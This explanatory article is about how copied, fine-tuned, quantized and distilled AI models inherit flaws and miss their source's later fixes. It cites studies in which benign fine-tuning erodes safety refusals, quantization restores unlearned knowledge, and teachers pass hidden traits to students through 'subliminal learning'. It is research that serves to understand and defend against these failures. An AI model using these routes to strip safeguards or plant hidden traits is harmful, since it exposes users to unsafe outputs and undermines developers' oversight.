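# How copied and distilled AI models inherit flaws and miss later fixes

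## How models are copied, and what counts as a flaw or a fix

Leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so most developers start with a model that someone else has trained. They either train a copy of it further or train a new model to imitate its answers. The model they start with is the source model, and any model that comes from it, directly or through other models, is a descendant. Descendants inherit much of what makes the source useful, but they can also inherit its flaws, such as a bias, a bad habit or a weak refusal to help with something dangerous. The branch point is the moment a descendant separates from its source. After that, the two change separately, and a fix that the source's developer makes does not reach the descendant unless someone applies it there too.

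A model's weights store what it has learned. A language model takes in text and predicts what should follow, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The weights are the numbers it multiplies its input by, layer after layer, to make each prediction. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of the resulting file as 350 gigabytes. Nobody can find a fault by reading such a file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes the parts of an AI system whose behaviour an engineer can work out by inspection, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained parts such as weights, whose behaviour shows only when they run.

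Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from Hugging Face, a platform that held 1.86 million models when researchers counted them in 2025. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders receive only its answers, so they can imitate the model but cannot copy its weights.

### Copying the weights

Every descendant that begins with a copy of the weights fits one formula:

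descendant weights = source weights + change

For an exact copy the change is zero, and the copy behaves as the source did when it was copied. A resumed checkpoint is close to an exact copy. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and anyone who has one of these saves, called checkpoints, can resume training from it. The resumed model inherits what the source had learned by the time of the save, but nothing the source learned afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even two runs from the same checkpoint will end at different weights, because small differences in the order of calculation on the chips grow over millions of steps.

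Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal drafts or medical notes. Hu and colleagues write the source's weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the change made in training to raise the probability that the model gives to the example answers. ΔΦ is zero before the first step, so the descendant starts with every fault of the source. Whether it keeps them depends on the new data. Training on contracts, for example, may leave a fault in the model's medical answers unchanged, remove it by accident, or make it worse.

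In full fine-tuning the change has as many numbers as the model itself. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, makes it far smaller. The source stays frozen, and the change to a weight matrix W₀ takes the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r can be as low as one or two. In the largest GPT-3 model, each matrix the researchers adapted has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so here too the descendant begins as an exact copy. The finished adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes. It contains only the change to the source, so a user has to load it onto the exact version of the source that its maker trained it on, and the resulting model inherits that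 version's faults.

Quantization uses no new data. It saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and would need about 88 at half a byte per weight. The change in the formula is the rounding error. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this can measurably lower accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning or lie near a decision boundary, although the quantized version often has the same name as its source.

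A merge combines the weights of several models, commonly by averaging them, without further training. If two fine-tunes of a source model with weights W₀ change those weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, an equal merge has the weights W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, which are the source weights plus half of each change. If only one parent had a correction, the merge gets half of that correction's weight change, but its behaviour does not necessarily improve by half.

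Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights and a few supporting files, such as the one that sets how text is split into tokens. The developer typically keeps the training data and training code, so people who build on the weights cannot check what data and code produced them.

### Imitating the outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and can be smaller or have a different design. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted a small model that generalised in the same way as a large one, because large models were too slow and expensive to serve to many users.

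A network ends in a score z for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that very small ones begin to affect training. For example, the teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. A student trained on both sets of probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s.

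For a language model, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as follows for each position in a text:

loss = −Σₐ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability that the next token is a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over a vocabulary that the two models must share. H(q), the entropy of the teacher's prediction, does not depend on the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the two predictions and is zero only when they match. Training can therefore lower the student's loss only by narrowing the gap.

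Suppose a teacher, partway through a sentence about a surgeon, gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2. A student that copies these probabilities has a loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives each word 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so training will push the second student towards the teacher's bias. The formula has no term for whether the teacher is right. Where Hinton and colleagues had the correct labels, they added a term for matching them, usually with a much lower weight than the imitation term, and found that erring towards the correct answer helped the student.

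Their best-known experiment shows how much a student can learn this way. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained without its help made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The student had never seen a 3, but it got 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test right after the researchers corrected one number that set its general reluctance to answer "3". It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. This was a small image classifier, and the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, so the result does not apply directly to students trained on a chatbot's written answers. But it shows that a list of the topics in the training examples is a poor guide to what a student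 has learned.

People copying a model often have only its written answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of teachers that outsiders can only query for text. The usual method is then supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers token by token. In the surgeon case, the training data don't include the teacher's probability of 0.8 for "he". But if the data contain enough answers, roughly eight in ten will use "he", and minimizing the average loss will move the student's probability toward 0.8. A single answer provides only one sample from the teacher's distribution.

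Newer methods have the student write complete answers of its own, called rollouts, and use the teacher's text to judge them, because a student trained only on finished answers hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that even these methods can't access the teacher's token probabilities, internal states or weights. Text can also transfer style better than ability, and Song and Zheng warn that a student that closely imitates a teacher's answer style may still be less competent than the teacher.

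Public records of which model came from which cover weight copying better than distillation. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a base model in the model card, the file that describes each model, and label the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge. The site's *Model Cards* documentation doesn't list distillation as an option. Records of the other relations can be detailed. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM Granite model over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized versions, and all later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes.

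### Three places for a flaw

Behavioural flaws lie in a model's weights. They include bias, a tendency to agree with whatever the user claims, and refusals that give way under light pressure. A copy of the weights has these flaws from the start, and a student model can learn them from its teacher's answers.

Other flaws lie in the files and code that travel with the weights. The tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered tokens, usually ships with the weights because both must use the same numbering. A chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. FriendliAI (2025), a company that sells model hosting, lists a missing template among common upload errors, and says that a missing end-of-sequence token, the signal to stop writing, can lead to endless or malformed output. Such faults look like bad behaviour, but correcting the file fixes them without retraining. The file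 format can also be dangerous. In February 2024, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them. An exact copy of such a file includes the malicious code, but a student trained on the model's answers does not inherit it, because the student has its own files.

Flaws can also come from the training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators were derived from Stable Diffusion, and nobody could establish how many. Deleting material from a data set does not change models already trained on it, so the fix reaches only models trained later on the cleaned data.

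### Fixes in the weights and fixes around them

A developer who finds a flaw in a model's behaviour can retrain the model, which puts the fix into the weights. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, or add a filter, a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or rewrites them. Users of a hosted service may notice no difference between a retrained model and a well-filtered one. But someone who copies the weights gets the fix only if it was made by retraining, because the prompt and the filter are not in the file.

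OpenAI acknowledged this when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that developers may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products, and that after release OpenAI can neither add mitigations against a determined attacker nor revoke access. Copying a filter along with the weights would only partly solve the problem because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes, users who run a model themselves can switch off any safety tool outside it. A company that hosts a closed model can change the one version that everybody uses, whereas the developer of an open-weight model "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

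Distillation, by contrast, can pass on outside fixes. Answers collected from a hosted service already reflect its system prompt and filter, so a student may learn from corrected answers even though the teacher's weights still have the flaw.

### A dated example

Suppose that a company offers a model called Alder, both as a hosted service and as a download. In January a batch of poor training data leaves Alder with a habit of agreeing when a user states a wrong dose of medicine. Nobody notices. In March one firm downloads Alder and keeps an exact copy, a second fine-tunes it on contracts and calls the result Birch, and a third collects Alder's answers from the hosted service and trains a student, Cedar, on them. In May the company discovers the habit, retrains Alder to remove it and adds a filter for dosage questions to its own service. In June matters stand like this:

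| Model in June | Branch point | Does it have the flaw? | Which fix does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, on the company's service | none | No | New weights and filter |
| Exact copy of Alder | March | Yes | Neither |
| Birch (fine-tune) | March | Yes, unless training on contracts happened to overwrite it | Neither |
| Cedar (student) | March | As far as Alder's answers taught it | Neither |
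| Alder, freshly downloaded | June | No | New weights only |

If the discovery and the retraining had happened in February instead, the exact copy and Birch would have started from corrected weights, and Cedar would have learned from a corrected teacher's answers. None of the three would have needed a separate fix, because the source already included it at the branch point. Training Birch on contracts could still have undone the fix later.

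Two changes to the example show that the date of copying alone does not determine whether a model inherits the flaw. If the company's February fix had been only the filter, the exact copy and Birch would have had the full flaw, while Cedar, trained on filtered answers, might have picked up little of it. And if Birch's makers had started in March from a checkpoint saved in January, the February retraining would not have helped them, because the weights they copied were older than the fix.

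## The competing views on what copies inherit and what reaches them later

People who build and study AI models disagree about how many flaws copied and distilled models inherit from their source, and about how many later fixes reach them. These questions are independent, so one researcher may think that copies inherit nearly every flaw but still expect fixes to reach them, while another may think that copies inherit only a few flaws but keep them permanently.

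### Flaws pass to every descendant

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred authors at Stanford University, states this view most broadly. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, and warned that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream".

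The argument combines two trends, homogenization and emergence. Homogenization means that applications increasingly share the same parts. In the 1990s many applications shared a learning algorithm. With deep learning they came to share the design of the network, and with foundation models they share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few models, such as Google's BERT. Emergence means that a model's behaviour arises from training without anyone specifying it in advance, so even its developer does not know everything it can do or where it fails. Together, these trends mean that many developers build on a component nobody fully understands and copy its faults without knowing they exist.

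Bommasani and colleagues compare the foundation model to an operating system, which can become a single point of failure because many programs depend on it. An attacker who plants harmful examples in the training data might affect every application built on the model. If the model has memorized private data, every application might leak it. Bias is a further problem because systems with a common source may all reject the same person. If companies used separate systems, a person wrongly rejected by one could try another.

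The word "all" in their warning goes further than their detailed discussion. They write that homogenization is not inevitable, that more research is needed on how uniform the failures are, and that developers may be able to remove a behaviour each time they adapt the model. They also describe how models can share a fault when neither is a copy of the other. Image classifiers trained on the same popular collection of photographs learned to recognize cows partly by the green grass behind them. A shared fault is therefore only weak evidence that two models descend from the same one. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested the effects of shared data and shared models separately. It found that sharing data appeared to make systems fail the same people more often, and then reported a second set of experiments on sharing a foundation model.

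Bommasani and colleagues wrote about models that others adapt. Later researchers extended their worry about inherited flaws to student models, which receive only a teacher model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering these outputs may fail even in principle, because a trait can pass through statistical patterns unrelated to its meaning, so a filter that looks for mentions of the trait would miss it.

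Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal update from its language model interpretability team, reports a similar difficulty with habits the team calls hereditary traits. One explanation the team considers is that a model in training infers, in effect, what kind of assistant would have written all of its examples. Removing the worst examples may not help if the others still suggest the same kind of assistant. The team's results suggest that students do not learn every trait of their teachers. Like Bommasani and colleagues, these researchers believe that a developer cannot tell which flaws a descendant has by looking at what went into it.

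### Inheritance depends on how the copy is made

Other researchers accept that flaws can pass from one model to another, but think that the details of training determine whether they do. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, apply this argument to the hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues described. For example, a student model might be trained to continue lists of numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student could memorize which digits the teacher tends to use. It could also acquire the preference for cats and produce the right digits as a side effect, if the preference and the digits are entangled in the weights. Both solutions satisfy the training objective, but only the second passes on the preference.

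According to Nief and colleagues, whether the student shows the trait depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter (the number r that sets its size) and on whether the surrounding text is the same in use as in training. A different system prompt can be enough to make the trait disappear. They conclude that the effect is a fragile artifact and an unreliable way for behaviour to spread. If they are right, a developer might avoid it by changing settings that seem unrelated to the flaw.

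Even if the transfer is fragile, it can still be harmful. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker choose the settings under which a hidden trait does transfer. They tested only open-weight models, and the traits they studied were mainly favourite animals. Cloud and colleagues had found their most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods OpenAI does not disclose.

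The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Cloud and colleagues report that the transfer requires a teacher and student with the same base model. Cloud concludes in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that developers need to worry about it in only a limited number of settings.

A second argument for selective inheritance is that a student model can learn its teacher's skills without adopting its attitudes. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American model on a Chinese model's answers to financial problems. They report that the student became better at financial reasoning but did not adopt the teacher's censorship of topics sensitive in China. In their view, earlier experiments relied too much on small, artificial cases in which researchers had steered the teacher towards a trait. A business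 that distils a model usually uses an ordinary teacher and task.

The three work for CTGT, a company that sells distilled models and advertises them alongside the result, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It has published its test questions and evaluation code, so others can check the finding. The flaw it tested for was also far from the subject of the training data. A student trained on the same teacher's answers about Chinese politics might well learn the censorship, because those answers would contain it.

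### Fixes stay where they are made

The case for this view starts from the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. OpenAI warned that it could not add protections to its gpt-oss models or revoke access after release, but that warning was about attackers who fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, not about every kind of fault. OpenAI can still publish a corrected version. Attackers will not install it, though, and other users will have it only if they learn of it and replace the version they have.

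If corrections after release are unreliable, a developer has to test the model before release. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that even these versions did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability. OpenAI also said that it could not be responsible for everything built on the models. It called its document a model card rather than a system card because other people would make their own decisions about how to keep their systems safe.

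Well-meaning users can also be stuck with old faults. According to Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, vendors usually release a major new version once or twice a year, retraining for each small fault costs too much, and customers keep using a model with known safety gaps between releases.

News of a flaw may not reach the source's developer either. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people who found a fault in an adapted model had no automatic way to report it to the developer of the original. Reports from several descendants could reveal a fault in the source that might look like a local problem in a single report. They recommended public lists of known issues, like those kept by open-source software projects, and labels that would let people trace a problem to its origin. Without these, the developer may never fix the fault.

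Fixes are harder to pass on when a model has a long line of descendants. The descendants of the IBM Granite model mentioned earlier span five generations, often with a different maker at each step. For a fix to the original to reach the last generation by retraining, each maker in the line would have to redo their own work on the new version.

### Fixes can travel

The simplest way to deliver fixes is to keep the weights private and host the model, so that a correction reaches every application that uses it. Bommasani and colleagues, the best-known source of the warning about inherited defects, also see an advantage in centralization. Descendants can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses, such as resistance to inputs designed to fool the model, so the foundation model can serve as what they call a security choke point. Like the maker of a web browser, its developer can spend far more on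 security than the maker of any single application could. A descendant with its own weights, however, can inherit only the strengths that the source had at the branch point.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of transfer to reach models that customers already have. Arif and colleagues propose a patch that a vendor can send out between major versions. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch is a short block of such lists that don't correspond to actual words, and the customer places it in front of every input. The model's weights don't change.

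To make the patch, the vendor needs a safer model to imitate, and needs only its written answers. Ideally, training would minimize

KL(safer model's predictions ‖ old model's predictions with the patch),

which is the same gap that distillation narrows. Since the vendor may not have the safer model's probabilities, Arif and colleagues approximate this in two steps. They first adjust the block so that the old model reproduces the safer model's answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the safer model's answer to the old model's. The method is in effect distillation used to deliver a fix, with the patch as the only part that learns. Like a filter, though, the patch stays outside the weights, so it protects only customers who install it and leave it in place.

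The other proposal is to move the fix itself, as a change in weights. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, start from the idea that the same fine-tuning should change two versions of a model in roughly the same way. If so, a developer who has fine-tuned a newer version can subtract its weights before the training from its weights afterwards, and add the difference to an older version:

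fine-tuned older version ≈ older version + (fine-tuned newer version − newer version)

Lin and colleagues call this backporting, the programmers' term for adapting a new feature or update to an older release. It requires no further training. They wanted to avoid repeating expensive work, and they mostly transferred general abilities, such as following instructions, solving mathematical problems and answering in a particular language. Safety fixes are a natural extension of the method, but they must also withstand people trying to get round them.

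### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Experiments and records can resolve much of this dispute, including the question of what survives when someone copies a model's weights and trains them further. Bommasani and colleagues expect both weaknesses and strengths to pass on, but one may last longer than the other. If further training weakens a model's refusals more than its biases, the descendant will be worse than its source even though nobody has added a new flaw.

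Both sides agree that a shared starting point matters for subliminal learning, but they disagree more about what outputs alone can pass to a student built on a different base from its teacher's. Google DeepMind found that some habits passed to such a student, while CTGT found that censorship did not. These results may both be correct, because the habits and the training data were different. *Imprinting* (2026) studies how a teacher's behaviour passes through ordinary task training to students with other base models, and tests whether later safety training removes what the student has picked up.

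Whether filtering works depends partly on whether the developer knows what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, write that all existing defences against subliminal learning require knowing the trait in advance. They propose looking for it in the student's weights instead. When a student trains on several datasets from one teacher, the effect of each task on its weights varies, while a hidden trait shifts them in a consistent direction. A developer could find that direction, strengthen it to see what the trait is, and then remove it. They tested this on animal preferences in students that shared their teacher's base, so the results don't show whether it works for more complicated habits or for students with a different base.

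Whether a fix reaches a model's descendants depends on people as much as on the models. A corrected version may be freely available while most descendants are still based on the old one. Evidence on this has to come from records of real releases, including who published a fix, who adopted it, and how long that took.

The last question is whether a fix can be transplanted into a descendant without damaging its other abilities or undoing its makers' work. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which presents another method of moving fine-tuning between versions, warns that easy updates could introduce errors and biases of their own, and calls for continued checking. Lin and colleagues found that their transfers worked best between models whose weights were close together and connected by a straight line along which performance does not drop. Owners of heavily modified descendants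 therefore have the least reason to expect a transplant to work, although they would gain the most from one, since the owner of an exact copy can simply download the corrected source.

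## Which flaws and safeguards survive when weights are copied

Most people who copy a model's weights then change them by fine-tuning or quantization, which may remove a flaw or safeguard the copy inherited. Fine-tuning can also leave an inherited flaw unchanged, as a model with only two weights shows.

### Why fine-tuning leaves old faults in place

A linear model with two input features, x₁ and x₂, makes the prediction

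w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose that the source has the weights (1, 3) and that the second should be 0, because x₂ has nothing to do with the answer. A firm copies the weights and fine-tunes them on its own data, in which the right answer y is always 2x₁ and x₂ happens always to be 0. Training reduces the squared error, ½(prediction − y)², by moving the weights against its gradient. For one example the gradient is

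(prediction − y) × (x₁, x₂)

The first factor is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the input. For the input (1, 0), the right answer is 2 and the model predicts 1, which makes the gradient (−1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weights from (1, 3) to (1.1, 3). Every later step also leaves the second weight at 3, and training ends at (2, 3). The descendant now makes no errors on the firm's data, but given the input (1, 1), it answers 5 instead of 2. All of that error comes from the inherited second weight.

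In general, the total change to the weights is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs. Training does not change a fault at right angles to this span, even if it runs longer or uses more examples of the same kind.

Data can also change a weight without correcting it. If every example the firm has is (1, 1) with the answer 2, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends at (0, 2). The model again fits the firm's data perfectly, but the second weight is still wrong and the first has moved away from its correct value of 2. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a sound part of a model while its results on the new data look perfect.

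If the second weight had been a correct value that protected users in some rare situation, instead of a fault, the firm's original data would have preserved it just as well. The linear model therefore gives no reason to expect flaws to last longer than safeguards.

The argument is only suggestive for large networks. It still holds within one layer, because the gradient for a weight matrix lies in the span of that layer's inputs. But those inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, and the outputs for a contract clause and a medical question have much in common. Training also changes the earlier layers, which alters what the later ones receive on every topic. Many training recipes also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, whatever the data, which would slowly pull the unused weight of 3 towards 0. New data therefore rarely leave a fault in a large model completely unchanged. Faults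 far from the new data should tend to persist, but only experiments can show how far away they need to be.

### Flaws that came through

Some early measurements used models much smaller than today's chatbots. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face. These models sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. The researchers chose ten pairs in which one model was a fine-tune of the other. They attacked both models in each pair with six techniques that alter a text slightly, for example by swapping a word for a synonym or changing a few letters, to try to make the classifier get it wrong. They took the starting texts from four standard collections of film and product reviews, a hundred from each.

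On average, 78.57 per cent of the samples that fooled the upstream model also fooled its descendant, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 71.3 per cent. Attacks that used a standard dataset already fooled the descendants 58.24 per cent of the time, so neither figure measures the share of weaknesses passed on through fine-tuning. Knowing the upstream model's weak points added about 20 percentage points. Even this difference may overstate inheritance, because some texts are probably easy to distort for any classifier and the comparison did not include unrelated models.

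Fine-tuning also changed how easy the models were to fool overall. In the eight pairs with the BERT design, the descendant did worse than its source, by 16.84 percentage points on average. In the two pairs with the Electra design, it did better. Qin and colleagues suggest this may be because Electra models learn in pretraining to spot replaced words, and several of the attacks make similar replacements. Two pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, but they show that a descendant can be harder to fool than its source. For language models more generally, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that inputs that defeat a public base model tend to work better on its descendants than inputs made against unrelated models do.

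Adversarial inputs test whether particular weak points carry over, while Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where a whole pattern of behaviour comes from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. To test for anchoring, for instance, the researchers asked a model what level of funding to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

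Chatbots are usually trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge quantity of text, and in instruction tuning it learns from examples how to respond to requests. To find out which stage caused the biases, Itzhak and colleagues tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, to separate real effects from chance.

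Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared an instruction dataset, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instructions. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

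Before instruction tuning, neither OLMo (0.04) nor T5 (−0.03) showed a significant bias on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After each had trained on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The tuned models apparently inherited a disposition that this test did not detect until fine-tuning brought it out.

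The study does not establish which aspect of the source model was responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining data, and training new models from scratch to separate these causes would have cost too much. The main experiment also used LoRA, which limits how far a model can move from its source and so might favour inheritance, but the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models make that explanation less likely.

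### Safeguards under further training

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested whether a correction made to a source model also passes to models built from it. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model with an added objective that reduced bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again, without any bias correction, on a new task, such as detecting hate speech or predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The reduction in bias carried over. In 2022, however, Steed and colleagues concluded that reducing bias in the source model had little effect on the models built from it.

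The linear model suggests how both results could be right. If the upstream developer has corrected the second weight from 3 to 0, the correction survives downstream training when x₂ is always 0 in the new data. But if those data contain the same misleading link between x₂ and the answer, training will push the weight up again. Likewise, a correction to bias could last through training on one task but disappear in training on another whose examples are biased.

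On this reasoning, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests should go on refusing them after fine-tuning on harmless data. It often does not. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open-weight chat models. They used each model as released and also made two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all of these on ordinary instructions and answers that contained neither harmful requests nor refusals. Finally they put a standard set of harmful requests to the models, and another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. For Llama, the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer was as follows:

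| Llama version | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 safety examples added | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| About 10,000 safety examples added | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The three Qwen versions gave unsafe answers to between 64 and 72 per cent of the requests after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Other abilities declined less. A version of Llama that the researchers had trained on science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent correct after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, and the equivalent Qwen model fell from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent.

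However, full fine-tuning in this experiment was harsh. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the released Llama model fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A firm that damaged its model this badly would notice and probably not use it. The LoRA results are a better guide to what a careful developer might release. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the same model still scored 65.3 on MMLU, so its owner could easily think the training had succeeded, but it gave unsafe answers to 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. LoRA did little damage to the released Qwen model, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.3 to 9.1 per cent.

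One explanation for such losses is that a few of the harmless examples happen to work against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking the examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful data, then training the released Llama model on the hundred least similar. This selection reduced the damage, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on a random hundred.

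One proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a small, easily disturbed part of the model. A language model learns to recognize harmful material in pretraining, and safety training then links that recognition to refusing. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. Within each block of weights, the most sensitive direction accounted for about 49 per cent of the total measured sensitivity on average, compared with 27 per cent for answers to science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the sensitivity of refusals in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold, while that of science answers had risen 1.2-fold. If refusal depends on so few directions, fine-tuning on data about almost any subject may disturb them.

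The recognition seems to survive. When the researchers measured the model's leanings layer by layer, the tendency to refuse still grew towards the output, but the tendency to comply grew faster. Replacing the fine-tuned model's last-layer state with the original model's restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's state largely determines the next word in any model. Repair is a better test, because a model that had lost all trace of the safeguard would presumably have needed more examples to recover it. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the damage from 100 examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama version with the most safety training, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version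 with 256 safety examples.

Other experiments found similar losses with different data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take spoken input also refused harmful requests less often while still recognising them as harmful. The rate of successful attacks on these models rose from single digits to as much as 87 per cent, but only after fine-tuning on harmless recordings that the researchers had specially selected.

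Developers can protect a safeguard while they fine-tune. *RefusalGuard* is designed to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals, and it kept many more refusals while the model still learned the mathematics. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, aim to guarantee that an updated model meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. They compute a region around the source's weights in which every model meets that standard. If an update would take the weights outside this region, their method moves the weights back to the nearest point inside it, so the standard holds whatever data the update used.

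Finding a region large enough to be useful is difficult. A region containing only the original weights is safe but allows no learning, and computing the largest safe region is intractable, so the researchers use simpler shapes that they can check. They tested the method on small image datasets, hate speech detection and adapting models to new languages. The guarantee covers only the property that someone has specified and measured, and the person fine-tuning the model has to choose to apply the method.

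### Safeguards under rounding

Experiments on unlearning have shown that quantization can remove a safeguard even though it uses no new data. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as a private record or a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six versions of unlearning to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Two versions had no check on what else the model lost, and they left it unable to answer any questions, even about material it was supposed to keep. The other four preserved more of the model's abilities, and models treated with them kept 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge on average. That figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers stored the same models at four bits per weight,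 but changed little at eight bits.

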